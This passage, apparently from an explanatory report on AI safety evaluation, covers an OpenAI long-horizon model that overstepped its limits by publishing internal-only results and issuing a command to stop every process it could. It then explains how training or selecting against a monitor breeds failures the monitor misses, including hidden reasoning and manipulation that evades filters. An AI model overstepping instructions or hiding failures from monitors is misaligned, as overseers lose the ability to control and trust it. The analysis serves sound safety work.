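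The decision also depends on which evidence can stop a release. After the sycophantic GPT-4o update, OpenAI decided that behavioural problems would block future launches, according to The Decoder's *What OpenAI wants to learn from its failed ChatGPT update*.

*Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a model that OpenAI paused after limited use by employees. The model, which can work alone for very long periods, took unwanted actions that the existing tests had not revealed, including publishing results that it had been told to post only internally. OpenAI turned the incidents into new tests and trained the model to remember its instructions better during long tasks. It also added a monitor that examines the whole sequence of actions, because each step can look acceptable when the overall result is not. The monitor can pause the work and ask the user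 to check it.

OpenAI then replayed a few situations in which the model had previously misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged all the ones they missed to be low severity. It restored limited access and, several weeks later, had seen no serious evasion of the safeguards.

OpenAI didn't publish a catch rate, and the replays used known situations, so they are weak evidence about new failures. One of the low-severity misses was a command to stop every process that the model had permission to stop. The command timed out before it ran, so luck may have kept the damage low. OpenAI doesn't trace the model's behaviour to a reward model error, but the same sequence of limited release, pause and retest would apply to such an error.

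### When the monitor becomes part of the score

Once a developer uses a monitor's verdict to choose outputs or train the policy, the verdict becomes part of the proxy reward. Optimisation then favours failures that the monitor misses.

Suppose 1% of outputs are failures and the monitor catches 90% of them. If the service discards every flagged output and draws another, the failure rate drops to about 0.1%. The monitor has missed all the remaining failures, so running it again on the delivered outputs would find nothing, and the developer could wrongly conclude that the service no longer fails.

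Training can do more harm, because it makes the failures that the monitor misses more common. Suppose the reward model scores every failure 5 points above a good reply, and the developer subtracts 10 points from any output the monitor flags. The table uses the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty with a weight of 1.

| Policy | Failures the monitor catches | Failures it misses | All failures |
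|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.9% | 0.1% | 1% |
| Trained on the reward model alone | 54% | 6% | 60% |
| Trained on the reward model and monitor | 0.005% | 13% | 13% |

Adding the monitor to training reduces failures from 60% to 13%, but the monitor then flags only one output in 20,000, fewer than before training. The developer may therefore release a policy that fails 13 times as often as the original. If the monitor were left out of training, it would flag more than half of all outputs, and the developer would never release the policy.

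Parts of this pattern have appeared in systems trained on users' reactions. Meta's heart score became a poor guide once the company trained a chatbot to raise it, and the simulated booking assistant learned a kind of manipulation that its filter often missed. OpenAI considers user ratings a useful warning sign, but they probably made GPT-4o more sycophantic once the company added them to the model's reward. No published experiment appears to have measured how many more failures a monitor misses after a large company makes it part of a reward signal.

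Training on a monitor's verdict can work when the monitor is very accurate, as it did in the number puzzle experiment by Khalifa and colleagues, which penalised detected cheating. A monitor will miss more when it has to recognise flattery than when it only checks for altered files.

Developers can keep some signals out of training and selection and use them only to measure the result. For example, a developer could train against one classifier and evaluate with another built from different data. If the two make similar mistakes, the second classifier will also miss many of the failures that training has made more common. Keeping a good signal out of training also has a drawback, because training on it could have prevented some failures.

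There is a strong case for keeping graders out of training if they read a model's written reasoning. Williams and colleagues rely on such graders to detect deception, and warn that future models may reason less clearly or learn to hide their intentions. If training penalised every failure visible in the reasoning, a model could avoid the penalty by not failing or by leaving the evidence out of its reasoning.

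A monitor that is never used in training still becomes less reliable if the developer uses it to choose between models. A developer who trains ten versions and releases the one with the fewest alerts is applying best-of-10 selection to whole models. This is much weaker selection than training every output against the monitor, but the released model's alert rate will still tend to understate its failure rate. A fresh random sample of that model's outputs, judged by people who played no part in the choice, would give an estimate without that bias.
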